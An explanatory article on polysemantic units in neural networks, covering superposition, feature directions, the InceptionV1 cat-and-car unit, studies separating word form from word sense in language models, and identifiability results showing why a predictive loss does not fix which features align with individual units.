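# Polysemanticity and entanglement of individual units in neural networks

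## Units, features and directions

A unit in a neural network is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. A unit, or neuron, is the smallest part of a network whose activity a researcher can read on its own, so an obvious way to explain a network is to write down what each unit detects. This works for some units, but many others do not detect one clear thing. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a clear unit in a language model would behave. It would be strongly active whenever the current word is "blue", stay near zero otherwise, and shift the model's output towards or away from blue-related concepts when someone turns it up or down.

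### Layers, units and training

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer is a list of numbers, its activations, computed from the list before it. If **x** is the vector of activations in one layer, the next layer is typically

**h** = σ(W**x** + **b**),

where W is a matrix of weights, **b** is a vector of offsets and σ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number separately. A common σ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Unit *i* is the *i*-th coordinate of **h**, so for a ReLU layer

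hᵢ = max(0, **w**ᵢ · **x** + bᵢ).

The dot in that formula is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. It is large when long vectors point the same way and zero when they are orthogonal, meaning at right angles. A ReLU unit therefore measures how well the incoming activations match its row of weights, and outputs zero when the match is below a threshold.

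The image classifier in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) has 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 units in its last three layers, with one unit in the final layer for each class of image. Earlier layers of such classifiers are convolutional, so the same weights apply at every position in the picture. Researchers call the resulting grid of activations a channel and often loosely call it one unit. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, the units in this sense are inside blocks called multilayer perceptrons, and each has one activation for every token (word or piece of a word) in the text.

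The weights start out random. Training gives the network an example, compares its output with the right answer, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The right answer is the label for an image classifier and the next token for a language model. Training supplies only inputs and correct outputs, so it doesn't specify what values the hidden units between them should take. Smolensky (1988) made this point about much smaller networks in *Proper treatment of connectionism*, and it still holds. A hidden unit may come to detect dogs, but the error has no term that rewards it for detecting only dogs.

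Unlike hidden units, output units get targets from the labels. In the classifier of Nguyen and colleagues, the output units were noticeably purer than the hidden units just before them, but the "ostrich" unit, for example, also fired for leopards and lizards.

### Features and their directions

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "contains a dog" or "is in French". This definition is loose, but the literature has no precise one. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three candidates and provisionally defined a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron. Barez and colleagues add that a network may use concepts that people have no word for. Both points matter here because calling a unit mixed presupposes a list of the features it could combine, and no one has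 a complete list.

The usual working assumption is that a network writes each feature along a direction in activation space, the space with one dimension per unit. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with values x₁, x₂, …, the layer's activation vector is

**h** = x₁**d**₁ + x₂**d**₂ + …,

where **d**₁ is the feature direction of feature 1. The features themselves may be complicated, nonlinear functions of the input; only this last step, from feature values to activations, is a plain sum.

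A unit also has a direction, called its axis, along which only that unit's activation changes. The central question is whether feature directions coincide with these axes.

The states of a layer with two units can be drawn as points on a plane, with unit A's activation on the horizontal axis and unit B's on the vertical axis. Such a layer might represent two features, "dog" and "car", as directions in this plane. In the convenient case, the dog direction lies along A's axis and the car direction along B's, so unit A's activation shows how strongly the dog feature is present.

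Now turn both arrows together, so that dog points along (0.8, 0.6) and car along (−0.6, 0.8). An image with a dog value of 2 and a car value of 1 puts the layer at

2 × (0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1, 2).

Neither unit now reports a feature. Unit B goes up for dogs and up for cars, and a researcher who collected the images that excite it most would find a pile of both. Yet the layer has lost nothing. The dot product of (1, 2) with the dog direction is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2, and with the car direction −0.6 + 1.6 = 1, which are exactly the values that went in. This clean recovery depends on the two arrows having length one and being orthogonal. (The example lets activations fall below zero, which the output of a ReLU cannot do.)

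Adding a third feature makes the readings inaccurate, because a plane has no third direction at right angles to both of the others. If "clock" points along (0.28, 0.96), then an image with a clock value of 1 and no other features produces a dog reading of 0.8. This error is called interference. Storing features along overlapping directions, typically because there are more features than dimensions, is called superposition. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has a plot of this kind, with five concepts in the plane of two neurons.

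How much harm interference does depends on how often features occur together. A given feature is absent from most inputs, a property called feature sparsity. Most photographs contain no dog, for example, and most sentences are not about tax law. In the artificial data of Elhage and colleagues, sparsity is a single number, the probability that a feature's value is exactly zero. If dogs and clocks almost never appear in the same picture, their directions can often overlap without doing much harm.

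Treating features as directions is useful but not quite right. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar, multiplying them all by the same factor. The direction stayed the same, but the network then classified the animal as a cheetah, so direction alone did not determine the classification. Barez and colleagues also note cases in which a concept seems to occupy a curved surface rather than a straight line. Still, most work on mixed units starts from directions.

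### Local and distributed representation

The practice of asking what a single neuron represents came from biology. Black and colleagues recount that for about a century neuroscientists followed a "neuron doctrine", the view that one understands a nervous system by understanding how its individual cells respond. Its successes included the discovery of cells in the frog's retina that respond to small moving patches and cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges.

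Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted two ways of representing entities in a network. In a local representation, each entity has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) credits 1986 work by Smolensky with the point that the concepts a network computes with need not align with its neurons. Slides from a University of Toronto course define distributed representation more carefully as a many-to-many relation between concepts and neurons. Under that definition, "distributed" describes how a set of concepts maps onto a set of units, so asking whether one unit is distributed makes sense only with respect to specified concepts.

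Hinton and his co-authors granted that local schemes are easier to understand, since the hardware mirrors the knowledge, but objected that these schemes are wasteful. A unit reserved for one rare thing is seldom on, so it conveys little information. By the standard formula, which they give, a unit that is on half the time conveys one bit, while a unit that is on one time in a hundred conveys about 0.08 of a bit.

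Their remedy was coarse coding, which they explained with a dot on a plane. Each unit is active when the dot is anywhere inside a large circle, and the circles overlap. A single active unit locates the dot only roughly, but the combination of active units locates it precisely, because the combination changes every time the dot crosses the edge of a circle. With larger circles, the dot crosses more edges as it moves a given distance. If each unit covered a separate small cell instead, the number of positions the network could distinguish along a line would grow only with the square root of the number of units. For *n* units with zones of radius *r* in *k* dimensions, the accuracy of coarse coding is proportional to *n* × *r*ᵏ⁻¹, so doubling the radius in six dimensions improves it 32-fold.

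The scheme works only if the features are sparse. If many dots crowd together, every circle contains several of them, and the pattern no longer distinguishes one arrangement from another.

Hinton and colleagues also saw a benefit in overlap. If similar things have similar patterns, a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions will automatically become somewhat more likely to predict that gorillas do too. Orthogonal patterns would prevent all interference, but also this generalisation.

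These ideas do not quite predict the units that later caused problems. A coarsely tuned unit covers neighbouring points, so its many meanings resemble one another. For items that do not lie in a continuous space, the 1986 chapter recommends assigning a unit to a set of items if membership implies something useful about them. Chimpanzees and gorillas form a sensible set, but it is much less clear how a set of cats and cars would be useful to a network.

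### The first reports of units with several meanings

In networks trained on photographs, researchers can investigate what a unit detects by looking at the images that activate it. Sometimes these images vary but have an obvious element in common. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a unit that detects both human and animal faces. The nine images that activated it most strongly were all human faces, but it also responded to the faces of a cat and a lion.

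Nguyen and colleagues found harder cases a year later. They used activation maximisation, in which a program starts from an image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to make a chosen unit more active, with a penalty that keeps the result looking like a photograph. For each hidden unit, they took the 1,000 images out of 50,000 that activated it most, sorted them into ten clusters, and started the program from an average of images in each cluster. If a unit responded to several kinds of thing, the different starting points might produce an image of each.

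In the fully connected hidden layers, visualizations of many units looked like an "amalgam" of unrelated concepts. One resembled something between a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 images that activated that unit most strongly included turtles and divers, and also whales and sharks, so perhaps it detected "something underwater". But images further down the list showed bells, human faces and trucks. The team then tried two methods for marking the pixels responsible. One gave mostly noise. The other highlighted curved outlines in nearly everything, so the unit may have been detecting a round shape vaguely like a pair of goggles. The team concluded that it could not tell what the unit detected.

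Black and colleagues credit this paper and one from the following year as perhaps the first to explicitly identify polysemantic units in image classifiers. But the unit that responds to turtles and divers is at best a candidate, because a shared cue that nobody thought of would explain its responses equally well. The same difficulty applies to any list of seemingly unrelated things that a unit responds to.

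### The cat-and-car unit

The best-known example of a polysemantic unit is unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. *Feature Visualization* (Olah et al., 2017) showed that it responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) described its triggers as cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The car fronts don't belong in the same category as the cat faces and legs.

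The argument that the unit is not responding to a hidden common property rests on optimised images. A photograph that activates a unit contains many incidental details, whereas the program adds things to an optimised image only because they make the unit more active. The 2017 article generated several such images at once and included a term that rewarded differences between them, so the program could not keep producing the same one. According to Olah and colleagues, the images for this unit contain the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. If the unit responded to some cue common to all of these, the program should have drawn that cue and could have left out the whiskers.

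The furry legs count against the idea that the unit responds to one feature shared by headlights and eyes, such as two round, bright things side by side. The comparison with the turtle and the diver also counts against it. In that case the program produced much the same hybrid from very different starting images, as one would expect of a single odd cue, whereas here it produced recognisably separate things.

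The evidence has weaknesses. *Feature Visualization* warns that the pressure to make images differ can introduce irrelevant details, such as eyes. People judged the results by looking at them. Olah and colleagues gave seven separate arguments for the curve detectors in the same network, including tests with synthetic images and a version of the detector with weights set by hand. Neither article examines unit 55 in that way. On balance, a shared visual property still seems unlikely.

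Other units also respond to several kinds of input. The *Feature Visualization* appendix shows another unit in the same network that responds to turtle shells and fretted instruments, and Black and colleagues found one in a version of that network that seems to prefer dog noses and metal poles. They also show a unit in the language model GPT2-Medium that responds to commas in lists, to words such as "small", "lame" and "tired", and to some prepositions. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a unit in ResNet50, another image classifier, that is highly active for lipstick and wild boars.

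These examples leave open why such units arise. The training objective did not specify a cat-and-car detector, or the curve detectors that the same network also learned. Finding strange units by eye shows that they exist, but it does not measure how mixed a unit is or how common such units are across a network. Measuring either would require some way of deciding which features count as unrelated.

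Units with several meanings make it harder to explain how a network works internally. Olah and colleagues point out that if a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which no one can consider separately. Researchers might find ways to work with such units, train networks whose units have fewer meanings, or look for feature directions instead of units, using tools such as sparse autoencoders.

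## What makes a unit polysemantic

The usual definition of polysemanticity depends only on what activates a unit. Olah and colleagues use this definition, as does *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023). *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) states it in terms of sets. A concept is a set of inputs, such as all pictures that contain a cat, and each unit has a set of inputs that activate it. The unit is polysemantic if its set covers several unrelated concepts.

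In their review, Barez and colleagues add a causal condition. They call a unit polysemantic if two distinct concepts each strongly activate it and intervening on those activations changes the model's behaviour related to both concepts. To test a unit that is active for French text and for recipes, a researcher would have to raise or suppress its activation on both kinds of text and check whether the model's handling of each changes. If later layers don't use the unit's output, it fails this test, whatever inputs activate it. The articles on the cat-and-car unit report no such intervention, so the unit meets the response definition but hasn't yet been shown to meet the causal one.

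The causal definition is also looser because it requires two distinct concepts, not two unrelated ones, so a unit for cats and dogs would count as polysemantic. It also sets no minimum for the causal effect, and in large models the effect of one unit can be tiny. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which switching off a unit that detects French text raised the loss by 8% in a language model with 70 million parameters. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the same kind of intervention raised it by 0.2%.

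### Spread-out features, superposition and mixed selectivity

A feature can be spread across several units, which is the converse of one unit having several features. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, calls such a feature polytopic, from the Greek for "many places". Olah and colleagues traced an example in InceptionV1. One layer has a unit that detects cars by looking for windows above wheels. The next layer has no pure car detector. Instead, the car feature is spread across several units that mainly detect dogs, which makes the feature polytopic and those units polysemantic.

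Polysemantic units and polytopic features often occur together, but they don't have to. If a network copies its dog feature onto ten units that represent nothing else, the feature is polytopic and all ten units are monosemantic.

Bleher says that polytopic features are in superposition when they overlap on shared polysemantic units. By that standard, the rotated dog and car features are in superposition, although they do not interfere. Shi and colleagues use a narrower definition that concerns only the feature directions. Each direction must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder (a rule that computes feature values from activations) must recover every feature to within a chosen tolerance. The dog and car directions do not meet this definition because their dot product is zero. The narrower definition is more useful because it separates cases that need different remedies. A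 rotation gives dog and car an axis each, but three features in a plane cannot all have separate axes under any rotation.

Superposition guarantees some mixing, because if two directions have a nonzero dot product, at least one unit must have a nonzero coordinate in both. But that unit may respond only weakly. A direction of length one spread evenly across 10,000 units moves each unit by only a hundredth of the feature's value, which a researcher looking for strong activations could easily miss.

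Neuroscientists use a seemingly similar term, mixed selectivity. According to *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, Rigotti and colleagues coined it for neurons in the prefrontal cortex that encode a combination of variables during a complex task. In a 2013 study, they recorded from monkeys performing a memory task. They found, according to *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, that a population's activity is higher-dimensional when single neurons respond to nonlinear mixtures of conditions.

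A small example shows why this could help. Let *a* and *b* each be 0 or 1, representing, for example, which of two pictures the monkey saw and which of two tasks it has to do. If three neurons encode *a*, *b* and the linear mixture *a* + *b*, the four possible situations correspond to four points in a plane. No weighted sum of these activities, followed by a threshold, can pick out the situations in which exactly one variable is 1. If a neuron encodes the product *ab*, the weighted sum *a* + *b* − 2*ab* is 1 in those situations and 0 in the others.

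The evidence from the brain is somewhat indirect. Shi and colleagues note that the measured activity reached its maximum estimated dimension only after the researchers enlarged the population by resampling, though a simulated population of purely selective neurons with the same noise stayed below that maximum. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues found in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (2014) that simple models with random connections only partly explained the mixing in recorded neurons. Orhan and Ma also showed in 2015 that, under certain assumptions about noise and readout, mixing makes the separate variables harder to recover.

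Mixed selectivity is a poor model for the cat-and-car unit. In the monkey experiments, every variable has a value on every trial, and the task can depend on a combination of variables. Cats and cars, by contrast, seldom appear in the same photograph, and no ImageNet label depends on seeing both.

### Polysemantic units without superposition

A unit can be polysemantic even when a network has no more features than dimensions, because the features may be orthogonal but lie off the axes, like the rotated dog and car. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* treats polysemanticity in general as a consequence of this freedom to change coordinates.

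Sometimes the calculation itself calls for a mixture. Suppose a layer of ReLU units has to multiply two numbers, *x* and *y*. Since

*xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4,

the layer can approximate each square with straight segments and subtract one from the other. Some of its units will then compute something like max(0, *x* + *y* − 1). Such a unit is active when *x* is large and also when *y* is large, so a researcher who varied one input at a time would call it polysemantic. Yet the problem has only two dimensions, and the layer may have hundreds of units.

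Whether a unit is polysemantic depends on what counts as a feature. Bleher illustrates this with a network that sorts points in a plane by the signs of *x* and *y*. If those signs are the features, a unit that computes max(0, *x* + *y*) is polysemantic. Someone using rotated coordinates could treat *x* + *y* as a basic feature and call the same unit monosemantic, and the weights do not determine which description is right.

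The network may also represent something in a form other than separate directions. Shi and colleagues describe work on language models in which the days of the week lie on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace of the activations. Altering the activations there changed the models' answers to questions about days. If a unit's axis pointed from the centre of such a circle towards Monday, its activation would be 1 for Monday and about 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday. If each day were counted as a separate feature, the unit would appear to mix at least three features, even though the network would represent only one circular quantity. This interpretation is disputed because compressing several correlated one-dimensional features into a layer can produce the same shape.

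In the extreme case, there are no features at all. Ten on-off units have 1,024 joint states, enough to give each of 1,024 memorised items its own code. Each unit is then on for 512 items, which may have nothing in common, so the list of items that activate it would look highly polysemantic. Theorists use such codes to prove how much a network could store, but many of their constructions need extremely precise weights, which training is unlikely to produce.

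Researchers do not know how much each of these mechanisms matters in practice. According to Shi and colleagues, no one has measured their relative contributions in a trained model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) lists several competing explanations and adopts superposition as a working hypothesis.

### One concept or two

Both definitions depend on a way to count concepts, and the count can change with the list of concepts used. A unit that responds to cats and dogs has two concepts if the list contains "cat" and "dog", but may have only one if it contains "household pet". The formal definition in terms of sets doesn't settle which list to use, because it allows any well-behaved set of inputs to be a concept. If the concept chosen for each unit is the set of exactly the inputs that activate it, every unit is monosemantic. Whether a unit counts as polysemantic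 therefore depends largely on which concepts are considered "unrelated", and the definition leaves that to the researcher.

It can also be hard to tell whether a real unit is polysemantic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* reports that Dreyer and colleagues found a unit in ResNet50 that is active for clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. The clocks and locks both have round dials with marks around the edge, so they could be one concept, but the birds don't obviously fit it. Another unit responds to hedge mazes and toy terriers. Both may have a curly texture, but that may only be an explanation people come up with after looking at the two pictures for long enough.

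Such stories are sometimes right, however. Olah and colleagues were at first confused by a family of units in InceptionV1 that turned out to have a single, simple function they hadn't thought of. The units respond to fine detail on one side and coarse patterns on the other, which is a useful cue for the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the disjunction problem, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes from Fodor (1987). Suppose an internal state usually occurs when a dog is present but occasionally when a fox is present at dusk. The state could represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or it could represent dogs-or-foxes-at-dusk and always be right. A list of its causes does not settle which. Teleosemantic theories instead appeal to the state's function, often what it evolved to do.

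Olah and colleagues call a unit polysemantic only if it responds to unrelated things. They call a unit multifaceted if it responds to related things that look different, such as dog heads facing left and right. In the network they describe, separate pathways detect the two orientations over three layers, and each pathway inhibits the other. The pathways then join in a unit that responds to both orientations. Joining them is useful for classifying breeds because a dog's breed doesn't depend on which way it faces.

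The same test could help with a unit that responds to both cats and dogs. If later layers use the unit only to favour animals over vehicles, it makes sense to treat it as carrying one concept. If they regularly use other units to cancel its response to cats when identifying dogs, it makes more sense to say that it carries two. The causal definition therefore has an advantage, but only if researchers examine what the interventions change, not just whether something changes. Many units will have later connections of both kinds, so some will remain borderline.

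Researchers can also explicitly choose how finely to separate the concepts within a unit, as the method in *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* allows. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) acknowledges that judgements of polysemanticity depend on the inputs, the procedure and the level of detail, so it only compares groups of units under one procedure. This can show whether some units are more selective than others, but it doesn't give an absolute count of polysemantic units.

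### Different meanings at different strengths

Both definitions look for strong activations, yet weak or moderate ones might carry information too. Imagine a unit whose activation *h* is 1 for a dog, 3 for a car and 0 otherwise. The next layer can detect the dog with three ReLU units, by computing

max(0, *h*) − 2 max(0, *h* − 1) + max(0, *h* − 2),

which equals 1 when *h* is 1 and 0 when *h* is 0 or 3. If a dog and a car appear together and their contributions add up to 4, the formula gives 0 and misses the dog. The scheme therefore works only if they rarely coincide. A researcher who looked at the inputs with the highest activations would see nothing but cars.

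Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, looked for polysemantic units in four language models, including GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B. They used labeled texts, such as news stories about the world, sports, business, or science and technology. For each label they ranked units by activation, and they called a unit polysemantic if it ranked near the top for more than one label. In GPT-2, the top 30% of units for positive film reviews overlapped by more than 60% with the top 30% for negative ones. This overlap is weak evidence of polysemanticity in the usual sense, because a unit that responds to film reviews in general would be on both lists.

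Their main finding was that a unit's activations for a given label roughly formed a bell curve, and that in the highest-ranked units the curves for different labels had different centres and limited overlap. Lower-ranked units and early layers had more overlap. The team then assigned each label the range μ ± τσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the unit's activation for that label and τ sets the width. When they tried to remove a concept by intervening only inside its range, they harmed other concepts less than when they disabled whole units, by up to 25 percentage points.

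So the level of activation carries usable information, but that doesn't show that each level has its own unrelated meaning. In one Llama unit, the stories near the centre of the science and technology range were mostly about chips and processors. Those near the upper end were about subscription plans and handset purchases, and those near the lower end were about runners and elections. These news topics could all lie along a single scale. *Polysemy of Synthetic Neurons* (2025) also reports that a unit's clusters of concepts overlap across activation levels and become more uniform near the top. If so, the examples that activate a unit most strongly make it look less polysemantic than it is.

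### A unit for both senses of "bank"

In language models, words with several meanings also make it hard to tell whether a unit is polysemantic. A unit that responds to "bank" in sentences about loans and in sentences about rivers seems to satisfy the response definition, since lenders and riversides are unrelated, but it may only be detecting the word. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information that one can identify in different contexts, and the word "bank" seems to count as one concept under that definition.

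To separate the two possibilities, researchers need inputs in which word and meaning vary independently. In code, for instance, "for" can start a loop or appear in a comment. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) therefore includes a set of inputs in which the target's token appears outside its usual role. Ready-made templates rarely provide such inputs.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, did this for ordinary English. They took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of sentences in which people have labelled the meanings of words, and chose two clearly different senses of each. They then paired sentences in a two-by-two design, so that the target words shared both form and meaning, only form (two senses of "bank"), only meaning (two synonyms), or neither. For each pair, they compared the activations of the multilayer-perceptron units at the target words, mainly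 by cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one.

In all nine models, from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, two senses of one word produced more similar activations than two synonyms did. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for two senses of one word and 0.076 for synonyms. The result also held in the three models tested on Wikipedia sentences.

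They summarise the difference as a lexical ratio:

R = (similarity with same word only − similarity with same meaning only) / (similarity with both − similarity with neither).

If the word contributes *w* to the similarity, the meaning contributes *m* and the two simply add, then R = (*w* − *m*)/(*w* + *m*), and the word's share of the similarity is (1 + R)/2. A ratio of zero means that the two contribute equally. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share fell from about 87% to about 65%. The ratio also started high and declined in other models, although in ELECTRA it rose again to 0.54 in the last layer.

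Most of the effect could be a trace of the input word that fades as the model uses the context. A model first replaces each token with a fixed vector, called an embedding, which is the same for both senses of "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa calculated R from these embeddings and got values between 0.71 and 0.89. R in the first layer exceeded this baseline in the six GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA models for which they report it, but often only slightly (0.735 against 0.713 in GPT-2), and it fell below the baseline in BERT and ELECTRA. By GPT-2's second layer, R was lower than in the embeddings. The comparison also favours the word somewhat, because synonyms seldom mean exactly the same thing. Only 251 of the 407 words had a usable synonym in the collection.

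For each unit and word, the researchers divided the difference between the unit's average activations for the word's two senses by its typical variation within a sense. They called units with a result above 2 sense-selective, and active units with a result below 0.5 sense-blind. Fewer than 1% of units were sense-selective at any layer of the smaller models. The researchers also looked, without using the sense labels, for units that respond reliably to one word and much less to others. In GPT-2, 67% of these word detectors were sense-blind and 0.1% were sense-selective.

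To test what the units do, they replaced the activations of chosen units with their averages, a procedure called mean ablation, and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. The results for GPT-2 cover 53 words, with 142 units in each group:

| Ablated units | Change in perplexity, sense A | Change in perplexity, sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
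| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The selective units mainly affected their own sense, and the sense-blind units had little effect on either. In a separate test, ablating selective units lowered GPT-2's accuracy at telling the senses apart by 8 percentage points from 73%, while ablating sense-blind units lowered it by less than 1. The perplexity figures for sense A are not very convincing, however, because ablating random units changed perplexity slightly more, in the opposite direction. In models of up to 345 million parameters, ablating selective units changed the output three to five times as much as ablating the other groups, but in models of 12 to 13 billion it changed the output only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much.

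These results show that the two definitions can disagree. A sense-blind "bank" unit responds to both senses, but if changing it affects the model's handling of neither, it is not polysemantic for those senses under the causal definition. However, a sense-blind unit is not always a word detector. Ait Hou and Hwa describe one sparse autoencoder latent that was sense-blind for 232 words and active on 47.5% of all inputs. They say that it encodes word form, but a latent active on almost half of all inputs can hardly identify a particular word.

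A standard score flagged some GPT-2 units as polysemantic, and about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated these units shared a word form. That figure applies only to a test set of ambiguous words. When the researchers corrected the score for word detection, they reclassified 6.5% of the flagged units in one middle layer and 10.4% on average across layers. They call this a conservative lower bound, because the correction considers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word, and it requires sense labels that most text lacks.

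Roughly nine in ten flagged units therefore stayed flagged. The study gives good reason to check whether a unit's strongest examples share a word before calling it polysemantic. But shared words cannot explain the cat-and-car unit, whose examples are photographs, or the GPT2-Medium unit that responds to both commas and words such as "small".

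## Why a predictive loss does not choose the axes

Training lowers a network's loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the right answers. A short argument concludes that lowering the loss gives no reason to expect units that people can name:

1. The loss depends on a network only through its outputs.
2. If each unit in a layer carries one feature, there is another network with the same outputs whose units carry mixtures.
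3. The two networks therefore have the same loss, so the loss cannot explain why training would end at the one with clean units.

*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives a general version of this argument. It splits a network into an encoder *h*, which turns inputs into a layer's activations, and a head *c*, which turns those activations into outputs. Many pairs (*h*, *c*) produce the same outputs on every input. The outputs determine a property of the layer exactly when all of those pairs share it. This is close to a definition, but it is a usable test because a single counterexample shows that the outputs don't determine the property. For instance, adding a unit that records the brightness of the photograph, with zero weight in the head, leaves the predictions unchanged, but the layer now contains information it lacked before.

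Clean units may still arise. Sevetlidis lists architecture, regularisation, data augmentation and optimiser bias among the things that can shape a representation. One of those, rather than predictive accuracy, would then explain the clean units.

### Rotating a clean code

Suppose a layer has two units that carry the values of two features, f₁ and f₂, and the next layer computes 2f₁ − f₂. Rotating this code by 45 degrees gives

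h₁ = (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and h₂ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2.

Both units now depend on both features. The next layer can rotate back, because

f₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and f₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2,

so it computes the same result as before if its weights change from (2, −1) to (3/√2, 1/√2). For an input with f₁ = 3 and f₂ = 1, the clean units have activations 3 and 1 and the rotated ones about 1.41 and 2.83, and the output is 5 either way. The same holds for every input, so the loss is identical. (The example has no ReLU between the layers, which turns out to be important.)

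Weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalises the sum of the squared weights, doesn't favour either of the two codes. The squares of 2 and −1 add up to 5, and so do the squares of 3/√2 and 1/√2. Rotating the weights that lead into the layer also leaves their sum of squares unchanged.

Any other angle works equally well, but only the four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees leave one feature on each unit. Any invertible matrix also works, not just a rotation. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* gives an example of a small linear system with "noun", "singular" and "animal" on its three axes. It then gives each concept a direction that involves all three coordinates, such as (0.5, −3, 2) for "noun", and the system's outputs stay the same. Weight decay, however, does distinguish some of these codes.

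This argument shows that the loss neither rewards nor penalises mixing. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, makes the stronger claim that training for predictive accuracy systematically produces entangled representations, and analyses this as an ambiguity in the choice of internal coordinates. That ambiguity shows only that such training permits entangled representations. The claim that training produces them needs a further premise about which of the equally good codes training reaches, for instance that it has no tendency towards the four clean ones.

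### The freedom in a softmax predictor

The final step of most classifiers and language models has the same freedom. Let **f**(x) be the vector of activations just before the output, and let **g**(y) be the vector of output weights for label or token y. The model gives each y a score, or logit, equal to **f**(x) · **g**(y), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(**f**(x) · **g**(y)) / Σ exp(**f**(x) · **g**(y′)),

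where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. Now take any invertible matrix A, replace **f** by A**f**, and replace **g** by A⁻ᵀ**g**, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose of A. Then

(A**f**) · (A⁻ᵀ**g**) = **f**ᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀ**g** = **f** · **g**.

Every score stays the same, and so do the probabilities and the loss. Since A need not be a rotation, perpendicular feature directions may not stay perpendicular.

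Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a converse. Under one condition, two models of this form that give the same probabilities on all inputs must have representations related by an invertible matrix. The proof compares the probabilities of two labels, a and b. The sum in the denominator cancels, which leaves

log p(a | x) − log p(b | x) = **f**(x) · (**g**(a) − **g**(b)).

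If a second model, with vectors **f**′ and **g**′, gives the same probabilities, then

**f**′(x) · (**g**′(a) − **g**′(b)) = **f**(x) · (**g**(a) − **g**(b)).

This is one linear equation for the unknown vector **f**′(x). If the representation has M dimensions, then M suitable pairs of labels give M independent equations. Solving them gives **f**′(x) as a fixed matrix times **f**(x).

The condition is that enough such pairs exist, which requires at least M + 1 labels. Language models easily have enough labels. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, note that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, while its representation has on the order of thousands of dimensions. But the image classifier that Nguyen and colleagues studied has fewer classes than units in its last hidden layer, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Marconato,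 Lachapelle and colleagues (2024), in *All or None*, dropped both this condition and the requirement that the two models have the same number of dimensions. Their result is a linear relation only between the parts of the two representations that affect the predictions.

Under the theorem's condition, two models with identical predictions cannot have representations that are arbitrary nonlinear scramblings of each other. If a weighted sum of activations gives the value of a feature in one model, another weighted sum does so in the other. In language models, the difference between the representations of "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". An invertible matrix keeps parallel vectors parallel, and Marconato and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, several such linear properties hold in all models with the same predictions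 or in none. Most invertible matrices do not preserve the property that a particular unit carries only one feature, so models with the same predictions can differ in it.

Roeder and colleagues looked for the linear relation in trained networks. They separately trained models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and found that the models' representations became more linearly similar with more data and with more hidden units, over a range of 64 to 8,192 units. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and found that the last layer was more similar across models than three earlier layers were. They measured similarity after finding the linear maps that best align two representations, so the result does not depend on how features are arranged on the axes.

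However, this result requires exactly equal predictions, which is an idealisation, and it can fail when predictions are only nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues constructed pairs of models whose predictions are arbitrarily close, although no linear map relates their representations. They permute the output vectors among the labels and move each cluster of inputs along with its label, which changes the cluster's neighbours. If the output vectors are long enough, both models give nearly all the probability to the right label, and their remaining differences on unlikely labels hardly affect the loss. They also found models on CIFAR-10 with similar accuracy and substantially different representations. Real training therefore allows representations to differ by more than a linear map.

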